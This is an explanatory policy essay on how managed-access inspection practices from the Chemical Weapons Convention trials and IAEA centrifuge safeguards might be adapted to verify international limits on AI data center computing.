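# Managed access for mock inspections of AI data centers

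## What inspectors would need to confirm and what the host would need to hide

Managed access is a way of inspecting a place that holds secrets. The host (the inspected state and the site's operator) negotiates with an inspection team over what the team may see, touch and measure. The team gets enough access to answer an agreed question about compliance, and the host may withhold everything else. Diplomats and engineers developed the practice for chemical plants, uranium enrichment halls and nuclear warhead sites. AI data centers, which house the processors that train and run AI models, would be a new setting for it.

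Inspections would be needed if rival states agreed to limit AI computing, for example by capping the size of training runs or pausing large ones. Each state would want to check the other's compliance, and at some point that would mean sending inspectors to data centers that hold a company's trade secrets and perhaps some of the state's. The inspectors would probably work for the rival state. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties and found that bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. If the host refuses them entry, the other state has to take its compliance on trust, but if it gives them unrestricted access, it may lose more from the inspection than it gains from the agreement.

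An essay in War on the Rocks describes a version of this dilemma from 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. According to the essay, the engineering task for AI is to "separate the compliance signal from the secret".

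In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue, due to meet by November, on what the White House calls "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Neither arrangement includes any means of verification (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). On 19 November Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*), so for now it makes more sense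 to rehearse inspections than to negotiate them.

### From the fence to the chip

Visitors to a large AI data center first see its electrical and cooling equipment, including a substation, transformers, backup generators and rows of cooling units. This equipment is hard to hide. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect satellites to identify the cooling equipment and infrared sensors to detect the heat.

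The chips sit in data halls, large rooms filled with racks, which are steel frames that hold servers. A typical AI server is a box with eight AI chips (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs), a pair of ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Meta (2024) described two clusters of 24,576 GPUs each, and the notes in *Meta's H100 clusters* divide each one into 3,072 servers in 1,536 racks, or two servers per rack. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes a newer design in which a single liquid-cooled rack joins 72 GPUs in 18 trays. An inspection procedure that counts boxes of eight would need rewriting for that design. Eight-chip servers remain in use, though, and *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports training experiments on servers with eight of Nvidia's recent B300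 chips.

The wiring lets thousands of servers work as one machine. Chips in the same server exchange data over very fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink, and servers exchange data over a network such as InfiniBand. Figures in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) for a working cluster of 504 chips imply that a chip exchanges data about 18 times faster with chips in its own server than with chips elsewhere (900 against 50 gigabytes a second in each direction). Training needs both kinds of link because the chips must combine their results at every step, and one slow server stalls the whole job. The cluster also has three physically separate networks for storage, management and traffic between chips, so an inspection team could trace the cables of one network without going near the others.

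*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, divides the computing side of an AI data center into four zones. The computing zone holds the racks of chips. The storage zone keeps training data and saved copies of models. The access zone receives users' requests through a gateway. The management zone monitors the other zones and runs the scheduler, the software (often Slurm or Kubernetes) that assigns jobs to chips. The scheduler log records which job ran, on how many chips, and when.

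The host's most valuable secret is usually the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. While a model trains or runs, its weights are held in memory packaged with the chips, and no single chip holds all of a large model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains how Meta split a 405-billion-parameter model across many chips, both by layer and within layers. At two bytes per parameter, those weights take up 810 gigabytes, while each chip in the 504-chip cluster has 192 gigabytes of memory. Someone who stole one chip would get at most a fragment of the weights, and probably nothing, because this memory loses its contents without power. Storage is a greater risk because it holds the complete checkpoints (saved copies of the model).

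| What the host would hide | Where it sits | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Chip memory during a run; checkpoints in storage | A device on a server port or the storage network; an administrator's console |
| Training code and methods | Shared storage; server memory | Open screens; job names in the scheduler log; detailed measurements |
| Training data | Storage; chip memory during training | The same routes as for weights |
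| Customer data | The gateway and its logs; servers that answer requests | Copies of the logs; captured network traffic |
| National computing capacity and its weak points | Inventories, wiring plans, repair records | Counts and outage records, above all over repeated visits |
| Military or intelligence work | Particular rooms, servers or jobs | Customer names; requests to keep certain rooms closed |

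A visitor walking down an aisle sees almost none of this, because weights, code and customers' requests are electrical or magnetic states inside closed boxes. The visitor can see the number of racks and servers, the make of the equipment, asset labels, cable routes, and any screen left on. The risk rises sharply if the visitor carries equipment, and even a sensor that doesn't touch a computer can collect useful information. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that when all the chips in a training job pause together to save a checkpoint, the data center's power draw can shift by tens of megawatts in an instant. A good power meter outside the hall could therefore show when a training run pauses and resumes.

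### The example site

Operators rarely publish everything an inspection plan would need, so the worked numbers here describe an invented site. It has 24,576 declared chips in 3,072 eight-chip servers, spread evenly over three data halls, so each hall has 1,024 servers and 8,192 chips. With two servers to a rack, each hall has 512 racks. Assuming each server draws about 10 kW at full load, the servers draw about 31 MW in total (3,072 × 10 kW = 30.72 MW), excluding cooling, storage and network equipment. The chip and server counts match those of Meta's clusters, but the halls and anything a host might hide in them are invented.

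### Four questions

Proposals differ on what inspectors should check. Wasil and colleagues list chip identifiers, activity logs, total computing power, signs of tampering, records of training runs, and whether the chips run only licensed code. To check that last item, inspectors would need to examine the host's software. A shorter list would cover most of what they need to verify limits on the amount and use of computing: how many chips the site has, how they are connected, what kind of work they do and, under a pause, whether they are off.

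Inspectors need to confirm the number of chips and get some assurance that the chips are real and of the declared type. At the example site, they must check that the total is 24,576 and not, say, 30,000. They do not need to know which customer uses which server. The host has already disclosed the total by declaring it, but it may need to hide related details. Serial numbers could show where and when the host bought its chips. A count of broken servers is also sensitive because outage patterns may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is, as the War on the Rocks essay on monitoring warns. Failures can be frequent, as when Meta logged 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, nearly eight a day, and traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

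**How the chips are connected.** Suppose an agreement capped any cluster at 10,000 chips (again an invented figure). The example site, with 8,192 chips in each hall, would comply if the halls were separate but break the rule if fast links joined them. Inspectors would need to know only the size of the largest group of chips connected by fast links. In practice, this may mean checking which cables run between halls.

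Two groups of chips are not always clearly connected or clearly separate. The chips in Meta's clusters are divided into eight pods of 3,072, according to *Meta's H100 clusters*, with full-speed connections inside each pod and about a seventh of that capacity between pods. An agreement would have to specify how low the capacity between two groups must be for them to count as separate. The wiring also shows only what a cluster could do. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* notes that its own hardware inventory lists the available paths but doesn't show which path a given transfer took.

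The related information that the host would need to hide is the full network plan and the know-how for making the network fast. Meta found that network utilization on its large clusters at first ranged from 10% to 90%, and that it reliably exceeded 90% only after Meta changed its scheduler, routing and communication software. Meta chose to publish that much, but another operator might regard the same information as a hard-won advantage.

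**What kind of work?** This is the hardest of the four questions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that a cluster that trains medical models can also train cyberweapons, so inspectors cannot look for a forbidden substance as they would at a chemical plant. They could more easily confirm the workload type, which is training, serving a model to users, or non-AI work. The least information they would need for this is one label for each block of chips in each period, such as "hall two, first week of March, serving".

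Labels of this kind are at least plausible, because the classes behave differently. Guo and Tomlinson describe training as reading data in large batches and saving frequent checkpoints, while serving produces many small reads at once. But the same signals in finer detail would reveal the training method, and the content of the traffic would identify the customers. Coarse labels also carry a risk. The War on the Rocks essay warns that a long series of summary reports may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and that a host must consider what future analysis could extract from data it hands over now. The host therefore has reason to negotiate how often it reports as well as what it reports.

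If an agreement required safety tests on every new model, inspectors would have to establish which model, data and code the host had used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to do this without exposing any of them, but says that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies involved.

**Are the chips off?** A server without power is fairly easy to recognize, and checking it carries little risk to the weights, since the chip's memory is empty. Because a pause lasts longer than a visit, the team also needs continuity of knowledge, an unbroken assurance from seals, cameras or its own presence that nobody has restarted or moved the chips since the last check. The most sensitive information here is what the host asks to leave running. If the host of the example site shut down two halls and pressed to exempt the third, the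 visitors would learn where the important work was.

### Routine visits and challenge inspections

Managed access offers several ways to keep answers this narrow. The host can shroud equipment so that inspectors see that an object is there but not its sensitive details. Inspectors can closely examine a limited number of randomly chosen rooms or servers, so that the host cannot know in advance which ones to clean up. An information barrier is a device that takes a sensitive measurement but displays only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar idea for AI, "limited access" that would let inspectors rule out an unauthorized training run without seeing exactly what tasks the chips perform.

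If the host hides too much, however, inspectors can honestly report only that they could not confirm compliance. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself or as a sign of one.

How much the host can prepare depends on the kind of visit. On a routine visit, inspectors check a declared site against its declaration, under terms that both sides have settled beforehand. The host of the example site would have time to clear screens, cover labels and move sensitive jobs. A challenge inspection comes at short notice because someone suspects a violation, and it may go to a site that the host never declared. Routine visits cannot find undeclared sites, so Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task from accounting for the known ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for both kinds of visit and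 has detailed rules on managed access. Of eight proposals for AI agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections.

States may still not use a right to call challenge inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to call formal challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that anomalies in monitored computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. The reluctance to accuse would be an especially acute problem in an agreement between the United States and China, since each is itself a great power.

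Short-notice inspections would also be hardest on the sites with the most to protect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that restrict physical access to guard weights, algorithms and user data against the most advanced state adversaries. Such facilities are meant to keep out the people who would make up a rival's inspection team.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers as "currently deployable" and cites earlier work that found no technological hurdle to periodic visits. It also reports that Brundage and colleagues consider the highest level of AI auditing "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level combines short-notice inspections with destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for active deception. The two ratings are compatible if the favorable one applies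 to a host that broadly cooperates, because detecting a host's deception is harder than gaining access to its site.

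## Chemical weapons challenge inspections and their trial runs

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans the development, production, storage and use of chemical weapons. A member state that suspects another of cheating can have inspectors sent to any site on the other's territory, declared or not. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, regulates these visits almost hour by hour. Several governments rehearsed challenge inspections at their own bases and factories before they signed the treaty, and some of what they tried ended up in the text.

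The inspectors work for the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and none may be a citizen of the accusing state or the inspected state. The accusing state may send one observer, who can stay in touch with that state's embassy throughout the inspection. According to *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a guide for companies from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the treaty's confidentiality rules do not bind this observer. The host, however, decides how much of the site the observer sees.

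### The clock

The accusing state's request gives the country, the point of entry, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. The exact location can follow, but the host must receive it at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours of receiving the request if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope.

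The two sides then settle the site's perimeter. The perimeter the accuser requests must run at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. A host that objects has 24 hours from the team's arrival in the country to propose another perimeter, which must enclose all of the requested one. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's proposal is adopted. This gains the host little, because it must still give access to the area inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country (up to 36 hours for the journey to the site, then 72 for the negotiation).

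From the twelfth hour, the host must record every vehicle that leaves the site. The inspectors take over when they arrive, working from a strip up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter, where they may also take air and soil samples. They may inspect departing vehicles under managed access, but not people, personal cars or anything entering the site. These rules make sense for drums of nerve agent, but they would do less to stop someone from carrying a disk drive out of a data center in a pocket.

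Before the team goes in, the host gives a briefing on the layout and safety rules, supplies a scale map, and may point out equipment, papers or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. The team then gives the host an inspection plan listing the areas it wants to enter, and the host may suggest changes. The inspection can last up to 84 consecutive hours, unless the host agrees to an extension.

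The US guide works out the latest hour for each step, counted from the team's arrival in the country:

| Step | Declared site, requested perimeter accepted | Undeclared site, perimeter disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Host learns the location | −12 | −12 |
| Host begins recording exits | 12 | 12 |
| Team reaches the site | 24 | 36 |
| Perimeter settled | 24 | 108 |
| Inspection begins | 27 | 108 |
| Inspection ends | 111 | 192 |

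The host of an undeclared site may therefore have 120 hours (five days) between learning the location and admitting the first inspector. It can use all of that time even if it does not object to the perimeter. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) presents a fictional case, written for a workshop of 28 experts, in which the host takes all the time allowed. It agrees on a perimeter, takes the team to the area 33 hours after arrival, and then keeps the inspectors outside for another 75 hours.

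Five days gives a site a long time to clean up, but chemical production tends to leave traces. After a trial described below, West German officials thought simple tests with mobile equipment could show whether a depot had held chemical weapons on the day of the visit or "a while before". A data center operator, however, could stop a training run and delete its records in minutes, so an AI agreement that copied the 108 hours would have to secure the scheduler logs at the start of that period.

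### What the host may hide

Paragraph 48 of Part X lists measures that a host may take to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The list is open-ended, so a host can propose other measures.

Under the simplest measures, staff may remove sensitive papers from offices, shroud displays, stores and equipment (including computers and other electronics), log off computers, and turn off devices that display data. A dark screen hides fairly little from inspectors at a chemical plant, because most of what they are looking for is in tanks, pipes and drums. In an AI data center, they would be inspecting the computers themselves, so this measure would need the most rewriting.

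Sampling is more sensitive, because a full analysis of a few drops could reveal a company's recipe. The host may limit the analysis to whether the sample contains chemicals on the treaty's three lists, known as schedules, or their breakdown products. In Tucker's fictional case, the host insists on "blinding" software that hides all other results from the inspectors. An information barrier for AI chips would work on the same principle, but nobody has drawn up an equivalent list of forbidden computations.

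The host may also offer random selective access, letting inspectors choose which buildings, or which rooms inside a sensitive building, to enter, up to a set number or percentage. In exceptional cases, the host may admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site. Fewer people then see the secret, but the rest of the team must rely on their colleague's report.

### What the host owes in return

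Even when using these measures, the host must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may also do what is necessary to protect national security, but it may not use either ground to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, paragraph 42 requires it to make "every reasonable effort" to settle the concern by other means. Paragraph 49 requires the same effort to demonstrate that each covered or closed-off object, building or vehicle has nothing to do with the suspected violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* more generally allows states to protect whatever they think necessary, provided that they still meet their obligation to demonstrate compliance.

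This duty does more for verification than any of the covers. A shroud over a tank doesn't help inspectors judge guilt, because an honest host with a trade secret and a dishonest one with a nerve agent would both want it there. But the honest host can lift a corner of the cover or let an inspector look into the room from the doorway, as paragraph 50 suggests. It can also produce records or allow a restricted test. A cheating host can safely offer fewer of these alternatives, so it has more reason to refuse. Its refusal then goes on record, because the inspectors' report must assess how much access and cooperation they received and whether it was enough for them to do their job. The Executive Council reads that report when it considers whether the host broke the treaty.

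How far the host must go is much less clear, because Part X does not define a reasonable effort and leaves the partial removal of a cover to the host's discretion. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, pointed out that the draft then under negotiation did not specify whether the inspectors, the head of the organization or the inspected state would have the final say in a lasting disagreement. The final text settles disputes over the perimeter with a deadline. For disputes over a particular room or cabinet, it provides only negotiation, and nobody on site can order the host to open it.

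If the private owner of an American facility refuses consent to an inspection, the Bureau of Industry and Security helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant, whose terms may affect how the inspection proceeds. Most large AI data centers in the United States belong to companies, so inspectors under an AI treaty would face the same problem.

Tucker's fictional inspection shows how a host could follow the wording of the measures and still defeat their purpose. Officials let the inspectors into five of a research laboratory's 15 rooms, picked at random by room number, and all five are empty. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area down a hallway and asks to see it. The officials refuse because the random draw did not select it. Under paragraph 49, the host would still have to provide some demonstration about the other ten rooms, even though the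 selection was random. If it offered none, the inspectors could only record that. In the story, they leave with "unresolved ambiguities", and the host's deputy foreign minister tells the Executive Council that the inspection was frivolous and demands compensation.

Negotiators can reduce such arguments by agreeing on a physical threshold beforehand. Greco describes one in the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks and other heavy weapons. Inspectors had no right to look inside a container with any dimension under two meters. A size threshold would not work for AI chips, but one based on power supply or network connections might.

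### The trial inspections

In 1984 the United States proposed challenge inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal. By late 1991 Greco saw a growing preference within the US administration for a limited right of refusal, because of concern about sensitive American sites. In between, several governments held trial inspections at home. According to Hansard (1990), the record of Parliament, the British government's stated aim was to test whether it could demonstrate compliance while protecting national security, "particularly at sensitive sites".

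Britain chose some very sensitive sites for its practice inspections. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) draws on six inspections that Cooper followed as technical adviser to the British delegation at the talks. In the early ones, the inspectors had to fight for every bit of access, and sometimes the building they got into was empty. They became frustrated, then more suspicious, and demanded more access. The British devised random selective access to break this pattern.

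At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the host let the inspectors choose 20% of the visible bunkers to inspect. Some of the chosen bunkers contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors waited while staff masked sensitive features, with checks that nobody going in or out removed anything. Because the inspectors chose the bunkers, the host could not have known which ones to empty. The inspectors did not learn how many weapons the station held in total.

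The other site that Cooper describes designed and produced components for nuclear weapons. The host divided its most sensitive building into about forty zones, whose boundaries did not always follow the walls, and let the inspectors choose up to 20% of them to visit. It subdivided a few of the zones and let the inspectors choose again among the parts. Staff covered many objects and areas, but each was too small to hold anything relevant to chemical weapons. Although one of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, Cooper reports that the team could not work out the building's purpose or how much material it held.

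Cooper concludes that the free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of them, but the arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion. If a host had hidden a violation in one of forty zones and the inspectors entered eight, they would miss it four times out of five. If the violation took up five zones, they would miss all five about 31% of the time (35/40 × 34/39 × … × 28/33). The method can therefore deter a host that is unwilling to run a one-in-five risk of exposure, and it is better at catching a large operation than a single cabinet, but it does not show that the unvisited zones are clean.

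West Germany's trial inspection got its results mainly from visible clues. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) describes an August 1989 visit to an air force ammunition depot of about 150 hectares, with about 35 ammunition stores and service buildings. The depot had a few days' warning. Five inspectors, two of them chemical weapons specialists, questioned the commander, toured the grounds by bus and then checked the medical station, workshops and scrapyard on foot. They looked at staff clothing, the treatment of liquid waste, and whether any vegetation was stunted. A depot that handles nerve agents needs protective equipment and rescue facilities, so their absence is evidence that a depot does not handle such agents.

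The team had what the report calls an "unexpectedly clear" idea of the answer before it reached the ammunition. It entered only two ammunition stores and did not open the sealed containers that held some of the munitions. The inspection ended after about six hours because the team did not expect to learn anything else significant. The escorts had declined to answer questions about guards and staffing. The report concludes that a host can cover papers and classified components and switch off computers without spoiling the inspection. It also warns that closing and watching all the exits of a large site would take a lot of time and staff.

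Other trials covered a wider range of sites. A chronology printed with Cooper's article lists a French army ammunition depot, which France called not particularly sensitive, and a Merck Frosst pharmaceutical site in Quebec, where Canada studied the effect on confidential business information. East Germany and Czechoslovakia each tested the procedure at a chemical facility, according to the German Democratic Republic's *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990) and the Czech and Slovak Federal Republic's *Report on a trial challenge inspection at a chemical facility* (1990). Britain moved on to trials at civil chemical plants and held two joint trials with Germany, according to the catalogue in CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*.

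Much of this reached the treaty. Cooper's December 1990 list of protective measures includes removing papers from offices, logging off computers, turning off data-indicating devices, shrouding, and random selective access. Paragraph 48 of Part X repeats several of these almost word for word. Greco describes an East German method in which inspectors begin with the least intrusive steps and go further only if the results call for it. The United States tested this method in two trials of its own, and paragraph 45 asks inspectors to work in much the same way. The West German organizers of the depot trial recommended requiring hosts to hand over operating data such as water and energy consumption, but Part X leaves the supply of particular information to negotiation. Negotiators of an AI agreement might want the stronger requirement, given how much a data center's electricity use can indicate.

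The trials also taught hosts and inspectors how to behave. In a talk summarized by Tucker, John R. Walker of the British Foreign Office told hosts that no building is too sensitive for some form of access, as long as they prepare the site carefully. Cooper likewise wanted each site to decide beforehand on the "irreducible minimum" it had to hide, start with a more restrictive offer, and move toward that limit if necessary. Walker advised hosts to take the time to answer questions correctly. He also warned them against being too helpful, because teams with a very obliging host began to feel that the host was leading them. He advised inspectors to set priorities early, follow paper trails, and avoid focusing too much on their equipment.

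The evidence has two weaknesses. According to Tucker, the trials that countries had run by 2002 all used teams of roughly ten people, while a real inspection of a major site could need many more. (The workshop's fictional inspection has a team of 30.) More seriously, neither Cooper nor the West German report describes a trial with a planted violation. The trials they describe therefore could not show how often inspectors would catch a guilty host, although they did show that an innocent host could satisfy inspectors and keep its secrets, which was what governments most wanted to know before signing.

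### An unused right

By May 2006, nine years after the treaty took effect, no real challenge inspection had taken place in the United States or anywhere else, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Yet Tucker notes that by 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay.

Tucker gives three considerations that would influence any request: politics, the protection of intelligence sources, and fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. Reluctance to accuse does not explain much on its own, since Washington was already accusing Iran in public. A formal request is riskier than a public accusation because it has to include the information behind the suspicion, which the accused government gets to see, and because the inspection may prove nothing. Tucker thinks inspectors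 are unlikely to find a "smoking gun" and more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies, which a host can dispute. A state that believes its own intelligence may therefore choose to keep making the accusation rather than risk an inconclusive report that weakens it.

Fear of retaliation is also plausible, especially for a country with many secret sites, but it is hard to separate from the other motives. A state can first take the milder step of asking for clarification, which may resolve some doubts. An American facility then has five working days to reply in writing. The right to request a challenge inspection can deter even if nobody uses it, although some of the officials and analysts whom Tucker cites feared that it would lose all credibility if it stayed unused much longer.

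Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose letting monitoring data trigger inspections of AI data centers automatically. No state would then have to reveal a spy or an intercepted call to justify an inspection, which strengthens the case for their proposal. Automatic triggers would help only at declared data centers, though. A hidden one would have no agreed monitoring, so a state that wanted it inspected would again have to decide how much of its evidence to show.

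## Nuclear inspections behind covers

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities annually. After the war, inspection teams uncovered an extensive secret weapons program that those visits had missed almost completely, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). In 1997 the agency's members adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which states can accept voluntarily. It gives inspectors more information and wider access. By 2017, 148 countries had signed a version of it.

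Wider access brings inspectors closer to unrelated secrets, so Article 7 of the Model Additional Protocol provides for managed access. The host may request it to stop weapons know-how from spreading, to protect commercial secrets, or to meet safety and security requirements. The host may also tell the IAEA in advance which places are sensitive. These arrangements may not prevent the IAEA from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

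Under Article 4, the host has little time to prepare. The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice and state its reasons. Inspectors already visiting a nuclear site can ask to see any other place on it at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. The host of a chemical weapons inspection, by contrast, may have five days.

On paper, Article 7 is also stricter than the chemical weapons rules. Under those rules, an honest effort to show that a covered object is innocent might be enough even if it convinced nobody. Article 7 instead protects the inspectors' ability to reach a finding. It does not settle who decides which activities are necessary, but the IAEA has some leverage because it writes the finding and can withhold a favorable one. The agency also has duties, and the preamble to the protocol that the UK government (2024) published refers to the need to take every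 precaution to protect industrial secrets and to keep inspections to the minimum their purpose allows.

The United States, which is allowed nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepted its protocol with an exclusion for national security. Both the United States and China would probably want a similar exclusion in an AI agreement, where it could greatly weaken inspections. If the host of the example site could exclude one of its three halls, inspectors could not verify a third of the declared chips.

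### Getting into the centrifuge hall

The IAEA had struggled with secret equipment at uranium enrichment plants long before 1997. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need up to about 5%, and weapons typically need about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the percentage slightly by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas, so plants connect many centrifuges in cascades. The same machines can make fuel or bomb material. The IAEA explained in a 1985 description of its inspection methods that an operator could produce highly enriched uranium by connecting fewer centrifuges in parallel and more in series, or by running the same gas through the cascade repeatedly.

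Inspectors can learn a good deal without entering the hall, because the uranium that goes in must come out. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains 7.11 kg of uranium-235, and produces 100 kg of fuel-grade uranium enriched to 5%, which contains 5 kg. The other 900 kg (the tails) should contain the remaining 2.11 kg, or about 0.23%. Inspectors can check these figures by weighing the cylinders of gas and testing their contents. If the product and tails together contain less uranium-235 than went in, some of it has gone elsewhere.

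This check fails if the operator secretly brings in extra uranium and secretly removes the product, because the declared quantities still balance. To rule that out, inspectors have to look for extra pipes and cylinders inside the hall. Operators did not want them there, since a visitor might learn how to build a centrifuge or improve one. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recollections from the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA negotiator recalls that the Almelo plant in the Netherlands refused to let inspectors in. He says staying outside was "fine" but gave no assurance that the plant was not enriching uranium to a higher level.

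According to Mark Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017), disagreements like this delayed a common approach for more than a decade. Even Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which were partners in enrichment, could not agree with each other. By late 1981, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would settle terms for Almelo with the inspectors on their own.

The project in Walker's title had begun in November 1980. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) describes it as a joint effort by six holders of centrifuge technology, the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. A US paper written for the project, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), narrowed 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures, with varying degrees of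 access to a planned American plant, to ten candidates for closer study.

In one of the least intrusive procedures that Gordon and colleagues considered, inspectors would wait outside while plant staff carried a sealed radiation detector through the hall. The host would need almost no warning, because it would not have to hide anything from the inspectors. But the inspectors would need proof of where the detector was at each reading and whether the staff had used it properly. Gordon and colleagues thought this option was the most technically difficult and doubted that it was feasible. Sending a sealed instrument into a data hall with the host's technicians would pose the same difficulty.

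In February 1983 the project settled on "limited frequency unannounced access", which means short visits to the cascade hall with little notice. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, a conference paper, reports that the project wanted the approach to apply equally to all technology holders. No company would then have to open its hall while a competitor kept its own closed.

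The IAEA's 1985 description lists what inspectors might do on these visits, depending on the plant:

- compare the cascade, and the pipes passing through the hall's walls, with drawings or photographs;
- measure radiation to estimate how enriched the gas is;
- take samples of the gas at certain points;
- put seals on some valves and on flanges, the joints where someone could connect another pipe.

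Inspectors would visit between four and twelve times a year, depending on how long an operator would need to rearrange the cascade and then produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. In the agency's example of a plant with twelve such visits a year, they account for twelve of roughly a hundred inspector-days. Inspectors spend most of the rest checking cylinders and records outside the hall.

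As a compromise, the operators let foreigners into the hall, and the inspectors accepted brief visits without a right to study the machines. The project could instead have kept inspectors out of the hall and monitored everything that crossed its walls. This would not necessarily have been less burdensome, since the IAEA thought it would require a "complex, costly and intrusive" system of seals and cameras.

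Later IAEA guidance for plant designers suggests marking out inspection routes that show inspectors the necessary pipes but not the proprietary parts. It allows curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors away from a location would not protect the secret well enough. Sensitive drawings can stay at the plant in a store that both the state and the IAEA have sealed. Neither can open it unnoticed, so inspectors can be confident that the drawings have not changed between visits. A data center could store its network plans the same way.

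The same guidance describes weaknesses in the 1983 approach. Some plants can switch to highly enriched uranium faster than the original planners assumed, so an inspection schedule based on the old estimate may leave too long a gap between visits. The agency has since added measures such as random inspections and instruments fixed to the pipes. Since 1996 its inspectors have also taken environmental samples in cascade halls. These samples can reveal traces of uranium enriched above the declared level.

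### Brazil's covered centrifuges

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to start an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. When IAEA inspectors arrived that April, Brazil barred them from viewing many centrifuge components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*. Brazil had not signed an Additional Protocol, so the two sides were arguing over how to apply an ordinary safeguards agreement.

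Brazil said its equipment was up to 30% more efficient than earlier designs and that competitors could steal the technology if they saw it. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that Brazil offered to let inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, along with the surrounding area. These tests would have helped inspectors check the declared uranium, but they still could not have seen any extra pipes inside the hall.

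The notice period was also a problem. Squassoni and Fite report in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that Brazil feared it could not cover the sensitive parts of its centrifuges in two hours. Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance* (2021) still gives operators two hours to admit inspectors who arrive unannounced. A host that may not have time to cover its equipment has reason to leave the covers on permanently. Inspectors then never see the equipment uncovered, so they need to settle in advance what has to stay visible.

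In October 2004 Brazil showed the inspectors the centrifuges' pipes and valves but still hid other components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). After another visit in November, Brazil's science minister said the plant would start up before the end of the year. The IAEA's spokeswoman said the agency was still assessing how to inspect it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*.

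Under the apparent compromise that Squassoni and Fite describe, Brazil could cover the bearings, the part of the centrifuge it considered most distinctive, in the first of the plant's four modules. For later modules it had to redesign the casings, presumably so that they would hide the sensitive parts without separate covers. The IAEA also got extra seals and surveillance where gas entered and left the cascades. According to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*, Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006.

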